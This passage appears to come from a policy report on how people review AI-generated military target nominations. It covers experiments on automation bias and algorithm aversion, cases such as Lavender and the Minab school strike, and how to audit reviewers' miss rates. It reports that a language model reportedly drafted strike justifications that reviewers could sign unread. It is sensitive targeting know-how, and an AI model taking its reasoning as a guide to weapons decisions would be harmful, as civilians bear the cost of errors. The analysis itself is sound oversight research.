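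More frequent rotation takes more staff time. With four reviewers always on duty and a three-minute overlap, changing every 30 minutes means 192 handovers a day and takes about 19 staff-hours, counting both people. Changing every two hours takes about 5 staff-hours. The airport pattern of 20 minutes on and ten off would raise the 83 reviewer-hours for the queue to 125 paid hours if the ten minutes were pure rest, though screeners usually spend them on other duties. With enough people on shift, rotation delays only decisions on live feeds that fall within a handover, by up to three minutes.

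## Experiments with military personnel on AI targeting advice

Few experiments have tested how soldiers, officers or cadets respond to AI advice about targets. In most of those that have, participants were reluctant to follow the advice. If working reviewers behave the same way, adding friction or planted test cases to the queue could make them reject more valid nominations without making anyone much safer. But most of these experiments were short, so complacency had little time to develop.

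### Cadets identifying aircraft in seconds

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 the cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or enemy. They based their decisions on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more, five easier and five harder.

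The cadets gave an answer and then usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They read on screen either that this adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right. The cadets could then keep or change their answer.

The civilians in the comparison came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the automation bias curve* (2024), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They summarise the earlier study as finding that automation bias followed a Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and people who know more are better calibrated. Only 25 of the 9,000 adults correctly answered both questions testing their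 knowledge of AI, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

### What the West Point percentages count

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias and algorithm aversion only on the easier pictures, where people could check the AI's advice for themselves.

| Easier pictures with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
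| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent look low partly because they include all trials, and the advice was wrong in only about half of them. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 7.8 per cent (20 of roughly 258) and 18 per cent (143 of 796). These rates are close to the predictions of the statistical model, which covers only those trials and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. An armed force that wants to know how often reviewers follow a false nomination should use the higher figures.

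The 45 per cent rate for "algorithm aversion" is harder to interpret. The number of trials counted is about what one would expect if it included every easier picture with AI advice, even when the advice matched the person's answer. If so, a cadet who was already right, received correct advice and kept the answer would count as averse.

Cadets were right on 77 per cent of the practice pictures. If they did as well on the test pictures, they were initially wrong on about 59 of the 258 that came with correct advice, and they corrected about 29 of those. Civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, so on the same assumption they were initially wrong on about 382 pictures that came with correct advice and corrected only 78. By this rough calculation, cadets ignored about half of the advice that would have helped them, and civilians ignored about four-fifths. The true shares are uncertain because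 the test pictures were harder than the practice ones. But the published counts don't support the conclusion that the two groups were equally averse to the advice, or that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

The civilians' automation bias also looks more reasonable given their practice score of 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a supposedly tested system. The difference between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures per person measure skill only crudely.

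Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better performance, but acknowledge they can't prove this. In their model, knowledge and experience of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians and all attended one US institution, while the civilians lived in nine countries.

### Claims about testing, and a first judgement

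The cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when they read on screen that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. The civilians changed their answers about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

However, the experimenters set the accuracy of the advice at random, independently of the description. The cadets responded to a claim they could not check. In a real unit, a supplier's false claim that its software is well tested could therefore make reviewers more willing to approve false nominations.

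The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the published switching rates are inconsistent. In the text, cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers and civilians 11.6 per cent. In the summary tables, the rates are 14 and 23 per cent, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. The tables leave out trials without advice, but including them would lower the rates only to about 12 and 20 per cent. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates, because cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians in both sets of figures.

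Everyone in the experiment also gave an answer before seeing the advice, which target reviewers normally can't do. Answering first might have kept the cadets from following more wrong advice, but the experiment can't show whether it did because no group saw the advice first. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, not errors of omission.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

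*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study, used a task closer to target review. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published the study online in July 2026. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limitations and about who is accountable.

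*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the advice came from human analysts than when it came from an AI system. The difference was clearest when a strike was likely to harm many civilians. Shereshevsky and his co-authors found no evidence of automation bias.

That finding means that participants didn't defer to AI more than to people, but it doesn't show that they checked either source well. A reviewer who approves 95 per cent of nominations from human officers and 90 per cent of those from software would count as averse to AI while approving nearly everything. When every nomination in a real queue comes from software, the commander needs to know how many false ones reviewers approve, which a comparison with human sources doesn't measure.

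It makes sense for reviewers to reject recommendations more readily when many civilians are at risk, because failing to catch an error would do more harm. But this applies whether the intelligence comes from a human or from AI. Extra caution towards AI is justified only if the software is more likely to be wrong in such cases, or if its errors are harder to detect. Participants may also have felt more exposed to blame if they approved a deadly strike based on AI advice.

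### Whether more detail improves scrutiny

According to Shereshevsky, the gap between AI and human intelligence closed when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026), contains the more cautious claim that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations.

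A higher approval rate could result from better scrutiny or just from greater willingness to approve. Suppose that reviewers of the earlier queue of 1,000 nominations, 10 of them false, distrust the software and wrongly reject 20 per cent of the correct nominations. Suppose also that more detail halves that rate. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Reviewers | False rejections (of 990) | Misses (of 10) | Total approvals |
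|---|---|---|---|
| Little detail, d' of 2 | 198 | 1.2 | 793 |
| More detail, d' still 2 | 99 | 2.4 | 893 |
| More detail, d' rises to 2.8 | 99 | 0.6 | 892 |

Reviewers miss twice as many false nominations as before if the detail only reassures them, but half as many if it gives them better evidence. Total approvals are almost identical in the two cases, so researchers who measure only approvals can't distinguish between them.

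In either case, the detail would save time. Avoiding 99 false rejections a day would save 33 hours at 20 minutes per follow-up, while reading the detail for 30 seconds per nomination would take about 8 hours. A commander who judged the displays by the backlog would approve of both, even though one doubled the misses.

The source of a nomination mattered less when participants had more information, which is still encouraging because they may have been judging the evidence instead of the label "AI". Testing whether their judgements improved would require false nominations with errors visible in the details, such as an image taken before a family moved in. Researchers could then compare how many false nominations participants reject with and without the extra information.

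### Australian trainees and labels on video

Unlike participants in the Israeli study, who judged intelligence about a target, trainee officers in an Australian simulation could see the person for themselves. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainees in 2024. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and controlled a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. In the clips, a stranger carrying a rifle, gun, camera or phone appeared near friendly troops. The rules of engagement allowed the trainees to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

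In some clips, objects on the screen had labels like those an AI vision system might add. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision.

The labels could have helped a great deal in one series of clips. If the statistical model is an ordinary logistic one, its estimates imply that in the clearer footage trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 per cent of the time when he had a camera. They apparently shot many people holding cameras, and correct labels made no detectable difference. In the other series, trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time in the clearer footage, so the labels could have helped only a little.

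With only 81 trainees, the experiment could have missed an effect of around ten percentage points. Dobos and colleagues also told the trainees beforehand that the labels might be wrong, and suggest that this led some of them to ignore the labels. A general warning may therefore protect people from bad advice but also lead them to ignore good advice. The experiment couldn't test this explanation because it had no unwarned group.

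The result applies best to crews watching a live feed. Someone reviewing a target list often can't observe what is in dispute, such as whether a man is a courier or a journalist, so they have less reason to trust their own eyes over the software.

### Telling operators about false alarms

One countermeasure is to tell people how often the software is wrong, and naval mine hunting offers a direct test of it. Automatic target recognition software marks possible mines in sonar images, and an operator decides which ones are real. Navies usually set the software to mark too many objects rather than too few, because missing a mine can be disastrous.

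In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested 70 people from a Canadian university community, not naval personnel. The software that marked mines for them was right on 83 per cent of images throughout. In one block of trials, it marked a mine in 12 per cent of the images without one. In another, it did so in 24 per cent but missed fewer real mines. Half of the participants were told the false alarm rate in advance.

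The informed group trusted the software more, and their criterion barely changed between the two blocks. The uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the software gave more false alarms. But knowing the rate did not improve sensitivity. Average accuracy was 81 or 82 per cent with the software and 84 per cent in a later block without it. People and software did no better together than apart, though they should have if they made different errors.

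At the start of each shift, a unit could take a few seconds to tell its reviewers the expected error rate. The sonar results suggest that this would keep reviewers' willingness to reject nominations steadier when a software update changes the mix of errors, but not that it would make them better at telling false nominations from correct ones. Half of the sonar images contained a mine, so the experiment can't show what happens when false nominations are rare.

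### Confidence after a night without sleep

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 36 active-duty US military personnel who were formally trained to detect threats on the sea floor and who stayed awake for more than 24 hours. They searched sonar data from practice missions, to which the researchers had added artificial targets. They did one session without help while alert, and three with software that marked possible targets but missed some and marked some things that weren't targets.

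Participants became more tired over the three sessions with software, but their detection accuracy held steady. Their trust in the software fell, and their confidence became less predictive of whether they were right. No participant did the task while tired without the software, so the experiment can't show whether the software kept them accurate.

Losing good confidence judgements matters because operators' confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or neutralise a threat, according to Smith and colleagues. A targeting unit might similarly save time by sending a nomination to a second reviewer only when the first is unsure. If 15 per cent of nominations in the earlier queue went to a second reviewer, this would take about 12 reviewer-hours a day, compared with 83 for a second look at everything. But tired reviewers would be worse at picking out the nominations that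 need a second look, which is a reason for rotation that studies measuring only detection don't show. Where rotation isn't possible, software could send some randomly chosen nominations for a second look, as well as those the reviewer doubts.

### Is complacency the main problem?

Shereshevsky argues that scholars have repeated the fear of automation bias in targeting so often that it could become conventional wisdom without good evidence. He points to algorithm aversion as a competing tendency, especially when stakes are high. He stresses, however, that his own result comes from one study with clear limitations. The West Point and Australian experiments give his argument some support, since cadets followed wrong AI advice fairly rarely and the Australian trainees hardly seemed to use the labels.

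He worries more about the number of targets. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy forces but don't require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have often held back partly because they could find only a limited number. Software that produces dozens of targets a day removes that limit. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software, such as presuming a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. None of the six countermeasures addresses this problem, because they are meant to catch false nominations and these targets are lawful.

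If reviewers do tend to distrust software, countermeasures that make them more suspicious could create a lot of extra work. In the earlier queue, following up false rejections takes about 23 hours a day if reviewers wrongly reject 7 per cent of correct nominations, and 66 hours if they reject 20 per cent. Seeding and friction could raise the 66 hours further. Evidence displays and corroboration would then be better choices, since they can give reviewers grounds for approving as well as rejecting.

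The case for worrying about complacency rests on conditions the experiments did not test. Cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and the AI's advice was right only about half the time, so they never had weeks of good advice to get used to. Kahn and colleagues themselves cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate, as a good targeting system would be, than when its accuracy varied.

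Participants also knew that researchers were studying them and that nobody would die. Real consequences could make reviewers more careful, but so could being watched. Real reviewers may work for months without anyone looking at how they decide. The pace of work may matter too. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian policy institute CIGI, warns that human judgement could become procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. An Israeli officer quoted in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) described spending about 20 seconds on each AI nomination in Gaza, although the Israeli military says analysts must investigate nominations independently.

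Even in short experiments, people are not always averse to AI advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random advice from a robot made people's identifications about 20 per cent less accurate. Participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian than one that someone was an enemy. This is mildly reassuring for target review, where the software's advice always points towards an attack.

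Bias and aversion can also occur together. In the face-matching experiments in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people overturned correct decisions by the software and failed to correct its mistakes. Human–software teams did worse than the software alone. A target reviewer could likewise reject a correct nomination because it looks odd and soon after approve a false one because it looks plausible. The same reviewer might also distrust new software at first and later stop checking its output.

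The experiments are good evidence that military personnel don't automatically obey an unfamiliar AI system, but weak evidence about people who have used an accurate one for months. They therefore don't justify dropping measures against complacency. It would also be a mistake to judge those measures only by how many nominations reviewers reject.

### An experiment that would decide between them

To test for complacency, researchers would have to let people get used to good advice before giving them bad advice. They could recruit serving targeting staff, train them all on the same replica system, and randomly assign them to three groups. At five minutes per nomination, each person would review about 96 in an eight-hour day.

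- In the early group, every nomination is correct until a plausible false one appears on the first morning.
- In the late group, every nomination is correct for four days, and the same false one appears on the fifth morning.
- In the seeded group, about one nomination in ten is a seeded false one, with immediate feedback, and the same test case appears on the fifth morning.

The test case would appear at the same hour in every group, so that tiredness late in a shift couldn't explain the result. The software would also record whether reviewers opened the source imagery. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a similar task, in which an AI system reported whether satellite data showed troops and participants could choose to review the data behind each report. That system was right only 67 or 84 per cent of the time, and a test of complacency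 needs a much more accurate one.

If fears of complacency are overstated, the late group should still be opening the imagery on the fifth day and should catch the false nomination about as often as the early group. If complacency is a serious problem, the late group should check less as the week goes on and miss the false nomination more often than the early group. If seeding helps, the seeded group should also catch it more often than the late group.

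Researchers could test for aversion to AI in the same experiment by telling half of each group that the nominations came from human analysts. Each person in the late and seeded groups would see hundreds of correct nominations, including some chosen because they look odd, which would provide plenty of data on false rejections. Comparing the rates of false rejection would show whether people distrust AI in particular, and whether the seeded group catches errors only by rejecting more nominations overall.

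Because the test case gives only one result per person, each group needs about 93 people, by a standard calculation, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 50 per cent. The three groups would total 279 people, about a seventh of the number in the Israeli study. If the early group works for one day and the other two for five, the experiment would take about 8,200 participant-hours, which is a lot to ask of units that are short of reviewers.

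Five days may still be too short for complacency to develop, and a simulation can't reproduce the consequences of a real strike. The researchers could raise the stakes somewhat by making the results count towards a reviewer's qualification. They could also repeat the test at the end of a night shift to add fatigue.

An armed force that already uses such software could get part of the answer much more easily by recording how long reviewers spend on each live nomination and how often they open the source imagery, then comparing their first week with their twelfth. This would take no reviewer time and delay no decisions. The records couldn't show how many false nominations got through, and some reviewers might speed up because they had become more skilled. But if reviewers opened the imagery for nine in ten nominations in the first week and only one in ten by the twelfth, the commander would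 have good reason to start seeding.

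## Wartime cases, official inquiries and the evidence for audits

Wartime cases involve reviewers on duty, real deadlines and real deaths, which the experiments with military personnel lacked. Most are known because something went wrong and somebody investigated, so they are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail.

### Patriot crews and the Navy's alternative

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the first fatal case, the operators' display showed a British Tornado jet as a missile heading for their battery. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could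 reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

Independent corroboration was therefore hard to get when the crew needed it. The board also thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. This supports friction, but only because new evidence was about to arrive, and a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may not survive.

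Kahn and colleagues attribute the crews' readiness to fire to the Army's choices. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, training relied on rote drills, and the system had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Yet in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required human approval, and a person approved the engagement.

The Navy's Aegis system works similarly and offers similar modes, but several qualified sailors take part in identifying each radar track, even when the system could do it alone. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can build automation bias into their doctrine and training, or work against it. The contrast supports that view but doesn't prove it, because a ship and a missile battery face different threats and each system has had only a few known disasters. Distrust of equipment can also be dangerous. A 1991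 Navy training manual warned that the device for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, and told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

### The Vincennes and its recorded data

When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time and reported that the aircraft was descending when the displays showed it climbing.

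The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had judged the aircraft harmless but did not challenge the cruiser Vincennes. A rule requiring another ship's agreement before firing might have prevented the attack, but it could also have kept the Vincennes from responding in time if the threat had been real.

These facts are unusually well established because Aegis recorded its own data. Investigators could compare what crew members remembered with the altitude the system had shown them. Without the recording, they would have had several witnesses who sincerely remembered a descending aircraft, and might well have blamed the system.

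### Eight hours of video in Kabul

Reviewers can make mistakes even when they have plenty of time. On 29 August 2021, US personnel followed a white car around Kabul by drone for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. No public evidence suggests that AI nominated him as a target, so the case is relevant to human review of video but not to automation bias.

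The Air Force inspector general found no violation of the law of war and blamed a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before launch, but only to someone looking for one. The inspector general recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions, and a review of how strike teams check for civilians. He also suggested assigning someone on the strike team to argue against the prevailing view.

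That role, often called a red team, is independent corroboration by a person allowed to disagree. The Pentagon included red teams in its August 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Army restarted a red-team course in 2023, and the special operations command added cognitive-bias training to its mission rehearsals. The Army later stopped paying the red-team instructors. No published trial has tested whether either kind of training prevents misidentifications.

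### Gospel, Lavender and the 20-second approval

The Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender are much closer to this report's subject, because both nominate targets for people to approve. Gospel proposes buildings, and Lavender flags people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. By their account, Lavender had at one point flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

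The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify people as terrorists. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that analysts must examine every target independently. If the officers are right, reviewers followed that rule in name only, but the officers may have described a departure from procedure or misunderstood one stage of a longer process. Nobody outside the army has seen the approval records, so it is impossible to say whether 20-second reviews were one man's habit or normal practice.

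Confirming that a target is male can reveal that a fighter has handed his phone to his wife, but not that the target is a police officer, an aid worker or someone who shares a fighter's name. Lack of time may not have been the real obstacle to a better check. Reviewing 37,000 nominations takes about 206 reviewer-hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,080 at five minutes each. Ten people working eight-hour days could do the longer review in 39 days.

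The officers also said that before the army relied on Lavender, staff carried out something like an audit, checking a random sample of several hundred nominations and finding about 90 per cent correct. If the sample was 300 and 30 were wrong, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. The check measured the software's errors but not how many of them reviewers would catch.

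### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on anonymous officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

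The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. Planners fed that entry into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges more than 150 data inputs for targeting and command. The system's recommended targets for the first day included the site.

Reviewers seem to have seen an old label supported by equally dated images. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing the New York Times, reports that officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This seems inconsistent with a commercial image from 2018 in which painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible. Officials may have had a poorer image, which would be a failure of evidence, or they may have failed to recognise what it showed, which would be a failure of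 review.

It is also unclear how long anyone spent reviewing the site. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, but preparing lists is different from reviewing a single nomination. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that human reviewers would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Without a recent image to compare with the old one, they would have had little reason to doubt the label.

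Several checks were missing or did not connect:

- An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system with no link to the targeting database.
- Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. Bloomberg's sources could not say why.
- No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.
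- US doctrine makes "target vetting", a check on the underlying intelligence, optional. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether anyone did it here.

If staff accepted the site because Maven raised no warning, they made an error of omission. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Since the strike, the company has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. If that function reads the same database, it may repeat the database's mistakes.

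Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target list over many years, while Bloomberg's also blame overreliance on Maven. The two accounts are compatible. People created the false entry, and the software turned it into a recommendation that other people did not question. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, but neither account rests on a published document. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that the reporting doesn't show an AI system deciding to attack.

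A current image or an open-source search would probably have helped, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Better object recognition would not have helped, because the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, and neither would longer deliberation over the same file. Checking for new information need not slow an operation, because a fixed site can stay on a target list for years and staff can recheck it in peacetime.

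Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, the software wrote the reasons that a written-reason rule is meant to make a person write, and a reviewer could sign them without having to think of any.

More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a human had verified the target. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was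 a war crime, and concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. That conclusion concerns verification as a whole and doesn't establish what any one reviewer did.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. We can infer almost nothing about the reviewers' miss rate from one notorious error among 13,000 strikes. They might have rejected hundreds of other false nominations, or none, and they might have approved others among the strikes that no journalist has investigated.

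Calculating a miss rate requires a count of the errors that reviewers caught, which disasters don't provide. Suppose two units each kill civilians in one mistaken strike. The first had 100 false nominations and stopped 99, while the second had two and stopped one. The inquiries into the two strikes could read almost identically, even though the units' miss rates were 1 and 50 per cent.

The cases also lack a comparison group. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose as the United States began using early Maven tools for targeting there, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. But the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, which could have increased the harm by itself. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare these strikes with similar ones from the same period that did not involve the tools.

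Hindsight is another problem. Once investigators know that a building was a school, every clue that reviewers ignored looks obvious. Investigators rarely examine the correct target nominations that had just as many odd features. Audits can avoid these problems if they sample ordinary decisions, including successful ones.

### What the log must hold

Auditors can only examine the records that were kept. The Vincennes inquiry benefited from a recording of data from the ship's Aegis system, but the recording could not show which numbers each sailor had looked at. A log for target review should therefore record both the evidence and how the reviewer used it.

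| Log entry | What it lets an auditor find out |
|---|---|
| The nomination as displayed, with software version and image dates | Whether the error was visible to the reviewer |
| Each file opened, and when | Whether the reviewer looked at the evidence against the nomination |
| Time spent, leaving out interruptions | Whether a real check was possible |
| First and final judgement | Whether the software or a colleague changed the reviewer's mind |
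| Stated reason, and any request for more information | Whether someone raised a doubt that others ignored |
| Later assessment of the target, and its source | Whether the decision was right |

Software can record most of this without taking reviewers' time or delaying a nomination, but the first judgement and the reason do take time, as other forms of friction do. Units also need to use the same terms for certainty. If "probable" means 60 per cent to one unit and 85 per cent to another, auditors can't compare their decisions. The 2022 plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty, and the DoD Inspector General found that the Joint Staff's work might not meet the plan's intent.

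Auditors should first judge each case without knowing the reviewer's verdict or the result of the strike, which limits hindsight bias. They also need evidence the reviewer didn't have. The Decoder reports that officials reviewed the Minab building several times without anyone updating the database. An auditor who opened the same file would probably have endorsed the target again.

### Why a low rejection rate proves little

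The share of nominations that reviewers reject is the easiest statistic to take from a log, but it is also easy to misread. The table shows three units that each reject 10 of 1,000 nominations.

| Unit | False nominations | False ones rejected | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Good software, reviewers who reject at random | 10 | about 0 | about 10 |
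| Poor software, weak reviewers | 100 | 10 | 90 |

All three report a rejection rate of 1 per cent. That rate alone doesn't show whether the software is excellent or the reviewers are rubber-stamping its recommendations. Review times help a little more. Someone who approves a recommendation in 20 seconds can't have watched an hour of video, though a short review may be enough if another team has already checked the evidence.

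### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose auditors check a random 100 of the 924 nominations that reviewers approve each day in the earlier queue. Three of the 924 are false, so the sample has a 71 per cent chance of containing no misses. A clean result would still be consistent with up to 25 misses a day, at 95 per cent confidence. If auditors checked 1,000 approvals and found three misses, the plausible range would be about 0.6 to 8 misses a day. At one hour per case, that larger audit would take 1,000 staff-hours.

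To estimate the miss rate itself, auditors need nominations they know were false, including those that reviewers rejected. The next table assumes that reviewers missed 30 per cent of false nominations.

| Known false nominations | Missed | Plausible range for the miss rate (95%) | Live nominations to assess, if 1% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7–65% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 15 | 18–45% | 5,000 |
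| 100 | 30 | 21–40% | 10,000 |
| 200 | 60 | 24–37% | 20,000 |

A unit that examined ten false nominations could not tell an excellent team from a terrible one. These ranges also assume that the errors are unrelated. If all ten came from one outdated database, auditors would learn little more from them than from a single case.

Comparing two periods takes even more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30 to 16 per cent, a unit would need about 141 known false nominations before the change and 141 after it. Live cases can hardly supply that many, especially for a single reviewer, who in the earlier queue sees about one false nomination per shift. Seeded false nominations, whose correct answers are known, can fill the gap if they resemble real ones.

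Auditors can find more errors for the same effort by concentrating on risky cases, such as very fast approvals, houses, and people identified only by their habits. Suppose the riskiest tenth of approvals, 92 cases, contains two of the day's three misses. Auditing all 92 and a random 46 of the other 832 would find about 2.1 misses on average, compared with about 0.4 for a simple random sample of 138.

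The 46 random cases are still necessary because without them, reviewers could learn which approvals nobody checks, and auditors would know nothing about nine-tenths of the queue. Each random case represents about 18 others, so auditors must weight it accordingly. One miss would imply about 18 in that part of the queue, with very wide uncertainty.

### What reviewers should answer for

Audits might also change how reviewers behave, apart from anything the audits measure. The experiments by Skitka and colleagues on accountability for accuracy and the Berlin experiments on individual feedback suggest this possibility.

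Those participants were volunteers in simulated tasks. With professional pilots, however, a 1998 flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Announcing audits may therefore do little to reduce errors among experienced staff who already regard themselves as responsible.

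In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it. A reviewer audited by a commander who wants more strikes knows which answer the commander prefers, so the auditors should be outside the approval chain.

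This evidence supports judging reviewers on how they reached a decision as well as on its outcome. A reviewer who checked the image date and asked for a second source did the job properly even if a good decoy then deceived them, while one who approved a correct nomination without opening any of the supporting material did not. None of these studies followed people for months, and none tested whether audits keep a target reviewer alert.

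### Gamed measures and defensive rejection

Once a measure affects someone's career, people will find ways to improve the number. Reviewers can open files without reading them if auditors count opened files, or leave a case on the screen without studying it if auditors count minutes. Auditors can make this harder by varying their questions and asking about the substance, such as what a file showed.

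Self-reported figures are weaker still. The Pentagon's tool for tracking its civilian-harm plan relied on offices to enter their own progress, and an official told the DoD Inspector General that the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had checked the entries against documents, but the inspectors could not get into the tool to confirm this.

A subtler danger is defensive rejection, in which reviewers turn down sound nominations to protect themselves. If reviewers are punished only for misses, one with a d' of 2 could start rejecting 30 per cent of correct nominations instead of 7. Expected misses in the earlier queue would fall from 3 a day to 0.7, and the audit would appear to have succeeded. But false rejections would rise from 69 a day to 297, and following them up at 20 minutes each would take 99 hours a day instead of 23.

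Auditors therefore need to sample rejections too. They should also report the two kinds of error separately, so that the commander can decide openly how many delayed strikes to accept for each prevented miss. If the commander wants reviewers to be more cautious, telling them so is more honest than using an audit to reward caution without saying so.

### Finding out what the target was

An audit depends on knowing whether a nomination was false, and a strike often destroys the evidence. Assessments after an attack can usually establish whether the weapon hit the intended building, but they are much less reliable about who was inside. If analysts count every dead man as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, the audit will show very few false nominations that reviewers failed to catch, however well or badly they checked.

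Unresolved cases can leave an audit's error rate highly uncertain. Suppose auditors examine 100 approved strikes and establish that 59 targets were legitimate and one was not, but can't settle the other 40. The share of false approvals is then between 1 and 41 per cent. Reporting "one error in 60" would assume that the unresolved cases resemble the resolved ones, which is doubtful because investigators learn more about places with surviving witnesses, open roads and working phones.

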